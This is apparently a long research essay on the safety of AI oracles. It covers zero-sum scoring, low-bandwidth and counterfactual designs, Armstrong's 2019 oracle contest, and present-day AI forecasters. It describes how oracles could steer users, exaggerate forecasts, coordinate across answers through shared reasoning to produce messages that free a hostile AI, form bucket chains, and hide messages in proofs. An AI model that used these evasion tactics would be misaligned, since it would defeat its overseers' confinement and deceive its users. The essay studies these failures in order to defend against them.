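Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. Each problem had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. Another network, with random weights, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the user's choice, so that an ordinary accuracy score would teach it to steer the user.

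The predictors trained on the ordinary score learned to steer the user to predictable actions, which made them the most accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept rising.

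Hudson produced the rival forecasts either by using a copy of the predictor that made identical forecasts or by switching off random parts of the network to get two slightly different ones. Both methods did significantly better than ordinary scoring.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Training with two slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than blocking the predictor from learning through its effect on the user. Training against an identical copy did about as well as blocking, which makes sense because the copy always gets the same score, so the predictor can't get ahead by changing the user's choice. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the user takes the action they disagree about.

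The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors, or had the user average the forecasts. They are good evidence that zero-sum scoring prevents steering when training would otherwise reward it, but these networks could not reason about each other or about who controls the scores.

### When one predictor knows more

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same truth, and it can fail if they don't. In a version of Chen and colleagues' manager example with slightly different numbers, developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has an 80% chance. Both predictors know B's chance, but only the first knows A's. The second believes it is 50%. If both forecast honestly, the manager hires B and both predictors score zero.

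The first predictor can do better by putting A at 81%. The manager believes the more favourable forecast and hires A, the worse developer. Under the squared-error score, the first predictor's expected loss is 0.012 for exaggerating by 11 points, while its rival's is 0.04 for being 20 points too low, so the first predictor comes out 0.028 ahead. This works whenever the rival's error about A is larger than the exaggeration needed to get A hired.

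If the manager averages the forecasts, steering is even easier. The first predictor can tell the truth about A and put B at 30%, which lowers B's average to 55%, below A's 60%. The predictor isn't penalized for the lie, because B isn't hired and the forecast for B is never tested.

It isn't always harmful for the people reporting to know different things. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) studies people who report at the same time without seeing each other's reports, so each of them thinks every option has some chance of winning. Under certain technical conditions, each person then does strictly better by reporting honestly, even though the final choice isn't random. An oracle that could predict its rival's report wouldn't have that uncertainty.

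Two copies of one model would usually share their knowledge, but they might also cooperate. In the 2019 *Contest* thread, the commenter evhub suggested a similar zero-sum score to stop copies of an oracle from jointly making people easier to predict, but called it "a very artificial fix". Ordinary training corrects each answer without regard to its effect on anyone, and the rival's score doesn't depend on the oracle's own answer, so subtracting that score changes nothing. Such training could as easily produce a predictor that values its copy's score as much as its own. Because the two scores always sum to zero, that predictor would have no reason to prefer honest answers to lies.

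If an oracle has a preference about the user's decision, that preference could determine its answers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who care which decision the user makes. Paying an expert enough to offset such a preference requires some idea of what the preference is, which designers would not have if their oracle had an unintended goal.

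The payments also sum to zero only while the scorer follows the rule. A hostile AI that had taken power could give both predictors a perfect score. If they expected this, both might give falsely bad predictions for the one action that would stop that AI, because honesty would gain either of them at most a small lead over the other.

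## Whether many short answers add up to a dangerous one

Even if each answer is limited to 5 bits, a thousand answers can carry 5,000 bits, enough to spell out a message of about 1,050 letters and spaces. No cautious designer would allow a single reply that long. A list of allowed answers therefore protects people only if nothing can coordinate the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem using two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, so they let an oracle choose among 32 answers. But their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could number the answers in binary, ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five, and join the halves.

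Having two oracles each give half of an answer is safe, they argue, if the designers can check the first half by itself. The designers run the first oracle, check its answer, reward it and shut it down, and only then start the second. The first oracle's reward is final before anyone has the second half, so it gains nothing from a dangerous combination and does best by giving the correct half. If the designers can't check the first half until they have the second, both rewards are still undecided when people read the full answer. Each oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message. If that message leads people to release them, both earn more than they would have by answering honestly.

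Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 full answers is dangerous. Two oracles working together can always produce it. If the first oracle is honest, the second can produce it only when the correct first half matches the first half of the dangerous answer, which is a 1 in 32 chance if the two are unrelated. Once the designers know the first half, only 32 full answers remain possible, so they can remove this risk by reading all 32 before they start the second oracle.

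Only some questions can be split in this way. Suppose a machine has stopped because one of its 1,024 parts is faulty, and the parts are arranged in 32 modules of 32. The first oracle names a module, and engineers replace it. If the machine runs again, the answer was right, and a second oracle can look for the faulty part within that module. But if the question is which of 1,024 stocks will do best next year, the user can't check the first oracle's choice of a group of 32 until the year is over, and by then the best stock is known too.

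Even if every answer in L is safe, some pairs of answers in L × L can be dangerous. Suppose ten hospitals each ask an oracle which of five suppliers will be most reliable. Any of the five names is harmless on its own, but if all ten oracles give the same one, a single factory fire could leave every hospital short of medicine. To vet the answers jointly, reviewers would have to consider nearly 9.8 million combinations, and each further question would multiply that number.

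The earlier limit on how much an oracle can raise the risk of a disaster weakens just as quickly. If answers drawn at random would cause a disaster one time in a billion, an oracle choosing one 5-bit answer can raise that to at most 32 in a billion. Oracles choosing two such answers together can raise it to at most 1,024 in a billion. With six answers, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the risk.

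Risk can also build up without any cooperation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) studies AIs that predict what people would write in imagined situations, and warns that each run has some chance, p, of predicting what a hostile AI would write instead. If the runs are independent, the first such answer comes after about 1/p runs on average. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one in a thousand runs is 63%. But the predictor may already have information that settles whether hostile AIs are common, even if its users are unsure. In that case, either all the runs are dangerous or none are, and asking more questions does not raise the risk.

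Users will be tempted to join short answers together, because long answers are more useful. *Contest* allowed one run of an oracle per episode and required entrants to justify using several on the same problem. One entrant, sandfort, proposed running low-bandwidth oracles in sequence, each with a small chance of erasure, and stopping at the first erasure. With ten oracles and a 1% chance each time, users would get all ten answers about 90% of the time and would rarely have to score one. sandfort acknowledged that adding erasures did not make a low-bandwidth oracle safer. Ten 5-bit answers make a 50-bit answer that nobody has vetted, so the short lists no longer protect users as intended.

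### Cooperation without communication

The two oracles in the 5-bit example have to settle on the same dangerous message. In 2019 Armstrong argued that cutting every connection between them might not prevent this, because oracles that can predict each other's reasoning do not need to communicate.

The argument relies on functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain it with two psychological twins who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

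Under causal decision theory, each twin chooses the act with the best effects. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other twin does, so both defect and leave with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, each twin asks which conclusion of their shared reasoning would be best. If one twin concludes "cooperate", so does the twin in the other room, and both leave with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

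Armstrong thought that oracles reasoning in this way would break both the low-bandwidth and counterfactual designs. Many low-bandwidth oracles could each supply a small part of a message that leads people to build a hostile AI, which would then give all of them the highest reward. No part would be dangerous alone. With 5-bit answers, a 500-character message would require 476 oracles, and the hostile AI would have to take power before any of the oracles' episodes ended.

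Two counterfactual oracles would be enough to be dangerous, because their answers can be long. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the other's 99% of the time. If the answer they read leads to a hostile AI, that AI can reward the oracle whose answer was erased. Each oracle can therefore help the other by giving such an answer, even though it gets no reward when its own answer is read.

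Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest forecast scores 0.80 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that including the dangerous content makes it less accurate, lowering its score by 0.01. If only one oracle includes the content, that oracle scores 0.79. If both include it, each scores 1 in 99% of its erasures and 0.79 in the rest, or about 0.998 overall.

A designer could try to stop oracles from each supplying part of the dangerous content by building one that follows causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of its own answer. Armstrong replied that other people's oracles might not follow it. If another oracle will supply its part regardless, and the resulting AI rewards only the oracles that contributed, then even an oracle that follows causal decision theory does better by contributing.

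An episodic reward does not prevent this either. Rubi and Johannes treat an oracle's decision theory as separate from whether it cares about later questions. An oracle that cares only about its current score can still cooperate with others to raise that score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a predictor that is unsure which of several predictors it is might choose answers that help them all.

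Armstrong did not claim that training would always produce such an oracle. Given the numbers above, cooperation would be advantageous, but Christiano objected in the *Contest* thread to predicting an oracle's behaviour from its incentives.

### Changing how the oracle decides

Armstrong's own remedy was a modified decision theory with two steps. First, the oracle works out what the other oracles would do if it, and every copy or prediction of it, gave a fixed default answer, such as a blank. It then treats their answers as fixed and picks its own best answer. A blank offers the other oracles nothing in return for the dangerous content, so they answer honestly, and the first oracle then does best by answering honestly too.

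The remedy fails if the other oracle can convincingly pretend that it will include its part whatever happens. The modified theory also leads to poor decisions in general. An AI that follows it defects against its own twin, so it would gain by replacing the theory with a better one, and designers would have to prevent this.

This remedy works less well for low-bandwidth oracles than for counterfactual ones. If low-bandwidth oracles all answer at the same time, the two-step reasoning removes their incentive to cooperate. But if they answer in turn and can see the earlier answers, the first can supply its part because it predicts that this will lead the next to add another. This is ordinary cause and effect, so neither causal decision theory nor Armstrong's version prevents it. A counterfactual oracle has no such incentive, because it gains nothing from what happens when people read its answer.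 Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn need the precaution from the 5-bit example, which is to settle each reward before asking the next question.

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can arrange oracles to prevent harmful cooperation. Cooperation is harder among many systems with different training and opposed goals than among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly. This is particularly true when each system makes a single decision, knows little about the others, and can make the plan fail by refusing to take part. Drexler adds that designers would want most of these conditions anyway, since varied proposers and critics give better answers.

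Yudkowsky replied that if twenty AIs much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not be confident that they can prevent it. The AIs would not need similar goals, only the ability to predict one another. Drexler answered that ruling out a promising approach takes something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to intelligence.

Short answers support Drexler's argument, because a plan that needs 476 contributors gives many of them a chance to spoil it. But the cheapest way to get 476 oracles is to run one model 476 times, and those copies would be almost exactly like the twins in the thought experiment.

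### Predictors that predict each other

A commenter on Armstrong's argument described a similar failure among oracles that have no goals. One oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world as it would be without its own answer. Suppose both forecasts happen to contain the same program for a hostile AI. In the world the crop oracle simulates, people still read the stock forecast, and the program in it takes over farming and makes the harvests match the crop forecast. This makes the crop forecast correct, and the stock forecast is correct for the same reason. The commenter thought many low-bandwidth oracles could fail in the same way, and that neither an episodic reward nor causal reasoning would prevent it.

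This is again the problem of several self-consistent answers, now with two oracles. The example shows that the dangerous pair of forecasts would be consistent, but harmless pairs are consistent too, and the example doesn't explain why the oracles would arrive at the dangerous one. In a discussion of ordinary training in the *Contest* thread, Christiano agreed that predictors trained on data from a world full of other predictors would settle on self-consistent answers, and asked why that was bad.

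A proposal by evhub in the same thread gives one possible reason. A person would answer a hard question with an oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle would be scored on how well it predicted the person's answer. Another commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with the same argument, one that convinces people to repeat it as their own answer. If people always complied, the oracle would score perfectly on all the smaller questions. A list of allowed answers would block this particular failure, since such an argument doesn't fit into 5 bits.

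Each prediction depends on the other without end, but this need not prevent idealised agents from reaching such a state. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws on mathematics that shows why, using reflective oracles. These are not AIs but abstract devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such devices can exist without contradiction. A real predictor might instead stop after a few rounds and guess the rest, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes it as worrying that nobody knows what guess the predictor would use.

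Simpler prediction systems already interact like this. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods by which several models serving the same population can reach a stable state, where no model could do better by changing alone. But small changes in the models' behaviour can greatly change the data they all learn from. When models and people learn from each other, some stable states are worse than others.

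One proposed fix is to have each oracle predict as if all the others were silent. Armstrong suggested scoring a counterfactual oracle on what would happen if an erasure hid its own answer and every other answer published during its prediction period. This would break the link between the stock and crop forecasts, but the designers would have to specify every other oracle in the world. The commenter who gave the crop example suggested letting the oracle find the others itself. Within its simulation, it would look for any process that reasons as it does and replace that process's output with a blank. This is like simulating a world in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7. It is hard to say exactly which processes should count as reasoning the way the oracle does.

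People also rarely ignore a powerful predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictor asked about a world where they do might predict that a hostile AI has already taken over there. The paper instead recommends that people commit in advance to erase some answers at random, so that a missing answer is weaker evidence of a takeover.

The Scientist AI predictor would gain no reward by cooperating, but the crop example does not depend on motives. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

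### A chain of overlapping forecasts

In the *Contest* thread, cousin_it suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message people would send back from a week in the future, and then explained why doing this repeatedly would be dangerous. Suppose that a hostile AI will appear on Friday unless something prevents it. On Thursday, people ask the oracle about Saturday. If an erasure hides the answer, the AI will control what happens on Saturday and can give the oracle a perfect score. It could choose to do so only if the answer would have led people to build the AI on Thursday night had they read it.

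The prediction period of an oracle asked on Wednesday about Friday now includes Thursday night's AI, and the same bargain can make the AI arrive even earlier. Armstrong called this a bucket chain, and it can continue back through any series of oracles whose prediction periods overlap.

The chain depends on some strong assumptions. As Dai noted, the hostile AI must be willing to accept a loss in the world where an erasure happened to gain a benefit in the world where it did not. Each answer must also make the AI appear early enough to fall within the previous oracle's period. The chain can only hasten an AI that would have appeared anyway, although cooperating oracles might create one.

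Short answers slow the growth of a hostile AI's influence over successive questions, but they don't stop it. One reader considered a yes-or-no question asked when a hostile AI has a 1% chance of appearing during the period. The answer gives that AI at most one bit of influence, which at most doubles its chance of appearing in the next period. If the chance doubled with every question, it would pass 50% after six questions.

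A *Contest* entry proposed limiting the influence more tightly with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The oracle would predict 100 messages that people might send back, and users would see only a summary with random noise added. With this noise, changing one message would alter the probability of any summary by at most 1%. A hostile AI that wrote ten of the 100 could raise the probability of a summary by only about 10%. Dai noted that this seemed to rule out every question Dai had proposed for the contest.

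A cheaper fix from the same thread is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides a forecast about the next N days. A counterfactual oracle forecasts only what happens after an erasure, so the period it forecasts would contain no other oracle that could pass anything back to it. With one question a day, a 1% chance of erasure and seven-day periods, oracles would be paused about 7% of the time, and users could insure against the cost. A hostile AI that appeared by itself within the seven days could still influence that one forecast, but not earlier ones.

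Armstrong also suggested limiting prediction periods to a few minutes. A hostile AI would have to appear, take power and reward the oracle within that time, so users could safely allow longer answers when the period is shorter. Even one gap between periods would help, because if no oracle's period includes a certain date, nothing after that date can influence the oracles before it. But everyone who runs an oracle would have to respect the gap, and cousin_it expected people to use longer or overlapping periods because they would get more out of their oracles that way.

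## Which useful questions survive the restriction

With all these precautions, an oracle answers rarely, briefly and only from a list, so there may be little worth asking it. Yudkowsky makes this objection in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* through an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this gains much.

Alice keeps tightening her design by sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, running the AI inside layers of simulation, and cutting its answers to a few bits delivered at a fixed time. When Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits, Alice says she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals might coordinate with future AIs, so any answer could steer people towards a hostile AI.

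In Alice's last version, people choose theorems beforehand, and the AI only tries to prove them from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker reads each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work but says the AI is now useless.

Alice would ask the AI whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He works at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, and estimates that if MIRI had always had such a box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a month. Most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems, and it seldom knows exactly which one it wants to prove. If Alice let the AI suggest theorems, it could again communicate much more than a yes or no, and could slip a dangerous trick into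 the design of a future AI.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI restricted enough to be much safer often has no obvious use. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page he co-wrote for the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more generally that someone who carries out an AI's plan without understanding it becomes the AI's arms and legs, so any channel that lets the AI do great good also lets it do great harm.

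This is a strong argument against using a low-bandwidth oracle to invent things, but Bob's standard is very high. He counts only achievements that would protect the world from other superintelligent AIs, and dismisses decades of progress in mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool. An oracle that doesn't meet this standard could still be well worth having. The dialogue also covers only briefly the questions where people can list the possible answers themselves but lack the resources to check them all.

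A comment on Arbital's page for the dialogue suggests a way to get more out of one-bit answers. If a puzzle's solution is a string of ones and zeros, the user can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then ask about the second digit, and so on until they have the whole string. A 1,000-digit solution would take about 1,000 answers. But an AI that deliberately left some questions unanswered could steer the user towards a solution it chose, so the method makes the oracle more useful by giving up much of the restriction.

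### When people have already made the list

A short answer can save a lot of work. Suppose a region has 1,000 possible sites for a well, only one has water, and drilling at each site costs $100,000. Drilling in a random order would cost about $50 million on average. An oracle could name the right site in 10 bits and save nearly all of that money, and drilling there would show whether the answer was right.

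The list has to be short enough to vet, and checking each option has to take enough work that people want help choosing. One entry in *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition for questions to ask an oracle, didn't meet these conditions. It proposed that an oracle guess the forgotten passwords of Bitcoin wallets, and that a program paste in each password so that nobody would read it. Another reader asked why, if people could list the passwords, they couldn't just try them all. Armstrong accepted the entry as in the spirit of a low-bandwidth oracle because people would see so little of the output, although it didn't meet the technical definition.

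The user doesn't always have to define success precisely. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its judges want without an explicit description, so people could use it for goals like "We'll know it when we see it". This makes many more questions possible, including which research project to fund, but the oracle then predicts the judges' opinions.

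### The two winning questions

The contest offered $350 for the best question for each type of oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. A good question had to be safe and useful. Entrants posted their questions as public comments by the end of August 2019 and named the type of oracle each was for. After seeing early entries, Armstrong also asked for the length of each episode and a way to settle the reward before the episode ended.

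Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for ideas that use an oracle to predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai and a commenter called William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to cousin_it for finding the bucket chain.

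William_S's question starts with a plan for building an AI with safe goals. People list lines of thought about the plan, such as open questions, possible failures and criticisms. The oracle picks one, and the researchers pick another at random. They spend a set period thinking about both, then judge which was more useful. A line of thought counts as very useful if it exposes a fatal problem that everyone had missed. The oracle earns its reward if the researchers prefer its choice.

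If the oracle chooses one of 200 lines of thought, its answer carries about 7.6 bits. The researchers don't have to trust the oracle, because they judge the criticism themselves. If its choice is poor, they have wasted some time.

The oracle only has to beat a random choice to be rewarded, as in one version of the research-funding scheme, so it may prefer a criticism that is sure to be mildly useful to one with a small chance of exposing a fatal flaw. Telling the judges to value fatal flaws highly doesn't help much, because a line of thought that exposed one would have won anyway. Rewarding the oracle for how much it beats the random choice by would help more.

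The list is a bigger problem because researchers most need to hear about flaws they haven't thought of, and the oracle can only name flaws they have listed. They could add "none of these" as an option, but they still wouldn't know where to look, and they might not be able to score that answer by the end of the episode.

An oracle that wanted a dangerous plan to go ahead could always avoid choosing the line of thought that would expose the danger. Researchers choosing at random from 200 lines would pick that one only 0.5% of the time. They would therefore lose little by following the oracle, unless they took its choice of a minor criticism as evidence that the plan had no major flaw.

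Dai's winning question, "Pre-Crime 2", asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The oracle gives a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or someone's browser history. If a search finds enough evidence, it leads to a more intrusive search of the people it implicates. The oracle's reward increases with the seriousness of the crime the second search detects. Dai thought this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce threats to humanity's survival.

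In the earlier bridge example, the oracle earned its reward when a bridge failed, so it did best by naming one that engineers couldn't save. Dai's scoring solves this problem because the oracle earns its reward when investigators find the evidence, even if they then prevent the crime.

However, the list of possible answers is enormous. Dividing the Earth's surface into squares ten metres wide gives about 5 trillion locations. If each has eight places to look, there are about 41 trillion possible answers, or 45 bits, roughly as much information as nine letters of text. Restricting the question to a city with a million addresses would reduce this to 8 million answers, or 23 bits, which is still too many to vet one by one. Reviewers might approve the whole list because each answer is only a place to search. But an oracle with a goal of its own could use a true answer to have a particular official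 arrested at a particular moment.

In Dai's more modest "Bug Finder" entry, the oracle names a place in a computer program and a type of bug. Experts look for that bug there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the bug is. With a million lines of code and four types of bug, there are 4 million possible answers, so each answer carries about 22 bits. A commenter on the entry points out that existing fault-locating software could narrow the search. If the software left 1,000 suspicious lines, the answer would need only 12 bits.

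In all three schemes, the oracle tells people where to look for something that already exists, and they can judge what they find without knowing why the oracle chose that place. This seems to me the best reply to Yudkowsky's objection, although it works only for problems that people can divide into places to look.

The contest's counterfactual entries can do more because they allow long answers. Dai proposed asking an oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, which might supply the new ideas that Bob's field lacked. But a commenter asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate readers.

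### Forecasters already in use

Several companies now sell AI forecasters that estimate the probability of an event, which is one of the simplest answers a low-bandwidth oracle could give. The best of these systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would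 appear 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score (average squared error) at about 0.039 on the platform questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI.

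The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this difficulty by having professionals and AI systems forecast the same new questions. In the spring of 2026, the two sides shared 99 scored questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 asked for a number and 9 were multiple choice. The site compares a team of its professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability, averaged over the questions. The last column below converts this into a typical ratio between the two. The scores come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

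| Season | AI team's score | AI probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89.3% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91.5% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 83.8% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 81.8% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals did better, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to the public, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead.

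An oracle's users often need harder kinds of forecast. A user choosing between options, for example, wants to know what would happen under each one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Forecasts about AI itself, which Yudkowsky's Alice would most want, have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it soon solved one.

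### What these systems share with the design

Like a low-bandwidth oracle, these forecasters can give a short answer to a question with a fixed set of outcomes, and people can score that answer with a proper scoring rule. But most of them are not confined as Armstrong required, because they search the internet before answering, and each search request is an output outside the list of allowed answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) treats these requests as actions that its forecasting agent learns to choose.

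They also reason at length in ordinary language. The reasoning adds no bandwidth if nobody reads it and the designers destroy it afterwards, but many systems show it to users or keep it. The agents in *AlphaBet* can keep a notebook for when they return to a question on later dates, whereas Armstrong wanted an oracle reset completely between questions.

People also read the forecasts and act on them. Metaculus plans to publish its own AI forecasts for every question in a 2027 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*. Toby Shevlane, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already trade on its forecasts and that this is probably having a small effect on markets. Mantic has also worked for the British government.

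Much of the training uses rewards close to those in the oracle papers. *FutureWorld* rewards an agent with the negative of its squared error once the real outcome is known, and gives the lowest reward, −1, if the agent doesn't state a valid probability. After eight consecutive days of training, the agent forecast better on a set of 500 questions. The agent answers training questions before their outcomes are settled, so this training could reward it for influencing events if people acted on its forecasts.

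Some developers reward a model only for choosing the right option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models built to make calibrated choices, predicts that this will produce overconfidence. Suppose four options have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being right, and the model draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. If it assigns the true probabilities, it is right 30% of the time. If it puts all its probability on the first option, it is right 40% of the time, so it earns more reward by overstating its confidence.

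Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for naming one outcome and its probability avoids this, but it gives a weak signal on hard questions. With g(o) = o², an honest answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01, so doubling the chance of being right adds only 0.0075. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a similar weakness in training on the Brier score alone, and got better results by adding a point for each correct answer. In the example, the extra point raises the averages to 0.0525 and 0.11, and the model still does best by stating its true probability. With the added point, the model trained in the paper answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples.

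### A number without a reason

A strict low-bandwidth oracle would give only its probability, but the AI forecasters on sale usually give more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, along with four reasons, 212 cited sources and suggestions for further questions. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question, which a low-bandwidth oracle would have had no way to clarify with Alexander.

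Alexander expects people to accept precise numbers from AI more readily than from human experts, because science fiction has taught them to expect such figures from machines. When a human expert gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, people complain that nobody can know that. His own reaction suggests that this acceptance of AI forecasts has limits. His movement supports a treaty to slow down AI, and when two AI forecasters put its chances at 1% and 2.2%, he decided the question was probably outside their expertise.

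Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting company, says that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of an outcome unless they also know the reasons for it and what would change it. Neither article reports an experiment on whether people act on unexplained probabilities. I suspect traders will accept them more easily than governments will, because a trader can test them with many small bets, while a government may face a decision only once.

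Adding an explanation removes most of the protection that a short answer gives. The explanation about colds is roughly 1,600 characters long, and plain text of that length can carry about 7,600 bits, over a thousand times as much as a whole-number percentage. It also gives the AI room to make the many factual claims that made chatbots persuasive in the earlier experiments. The explanation's suggestions for further questions could influence what the user asks next.

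The scoring rule doesn't make the explanation honest either, because it scores only the probability. An oracle could give an accurate probability and still choose its stated reasons to influence the reader. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can lead it to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning. The explanation might sound convincing but be a poor guide to why the event was likely.

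Checking that an explanation is correct would not rule out a hidden message. In the *Contest* thread, an entrant assumed that a valid formal proof couldn't contain one, and Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one in unnecessary steps. Another reader suggested accepting only the shortest proof, with a program checking that no shorter one existed. But no comparable test exists for the shortest correct explanation of why a candidate will probably lose.

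A user could instead write 20 possible reasons in advance and let the oracle choose three of them along with its percentage. This allows 115,140 answers, or 16.8 bits, and reviewers could read all 20 reasons beforehand. But nobody could tell from the outcome whether the oracle had chosen the reasons that led to its forecast.

The user could ask for conditional probabilities, which can be scored. For the question about colds, the oracle could state the chance of success if a vaccine passes its trials by 2035 and the chance if none does. Two whole-number percentages take 13.3 bits, and the user could see from them how much the vaccine matters. But only the forecast whose condition came true could be scored, and the user would have to think of the vaccine before asking.
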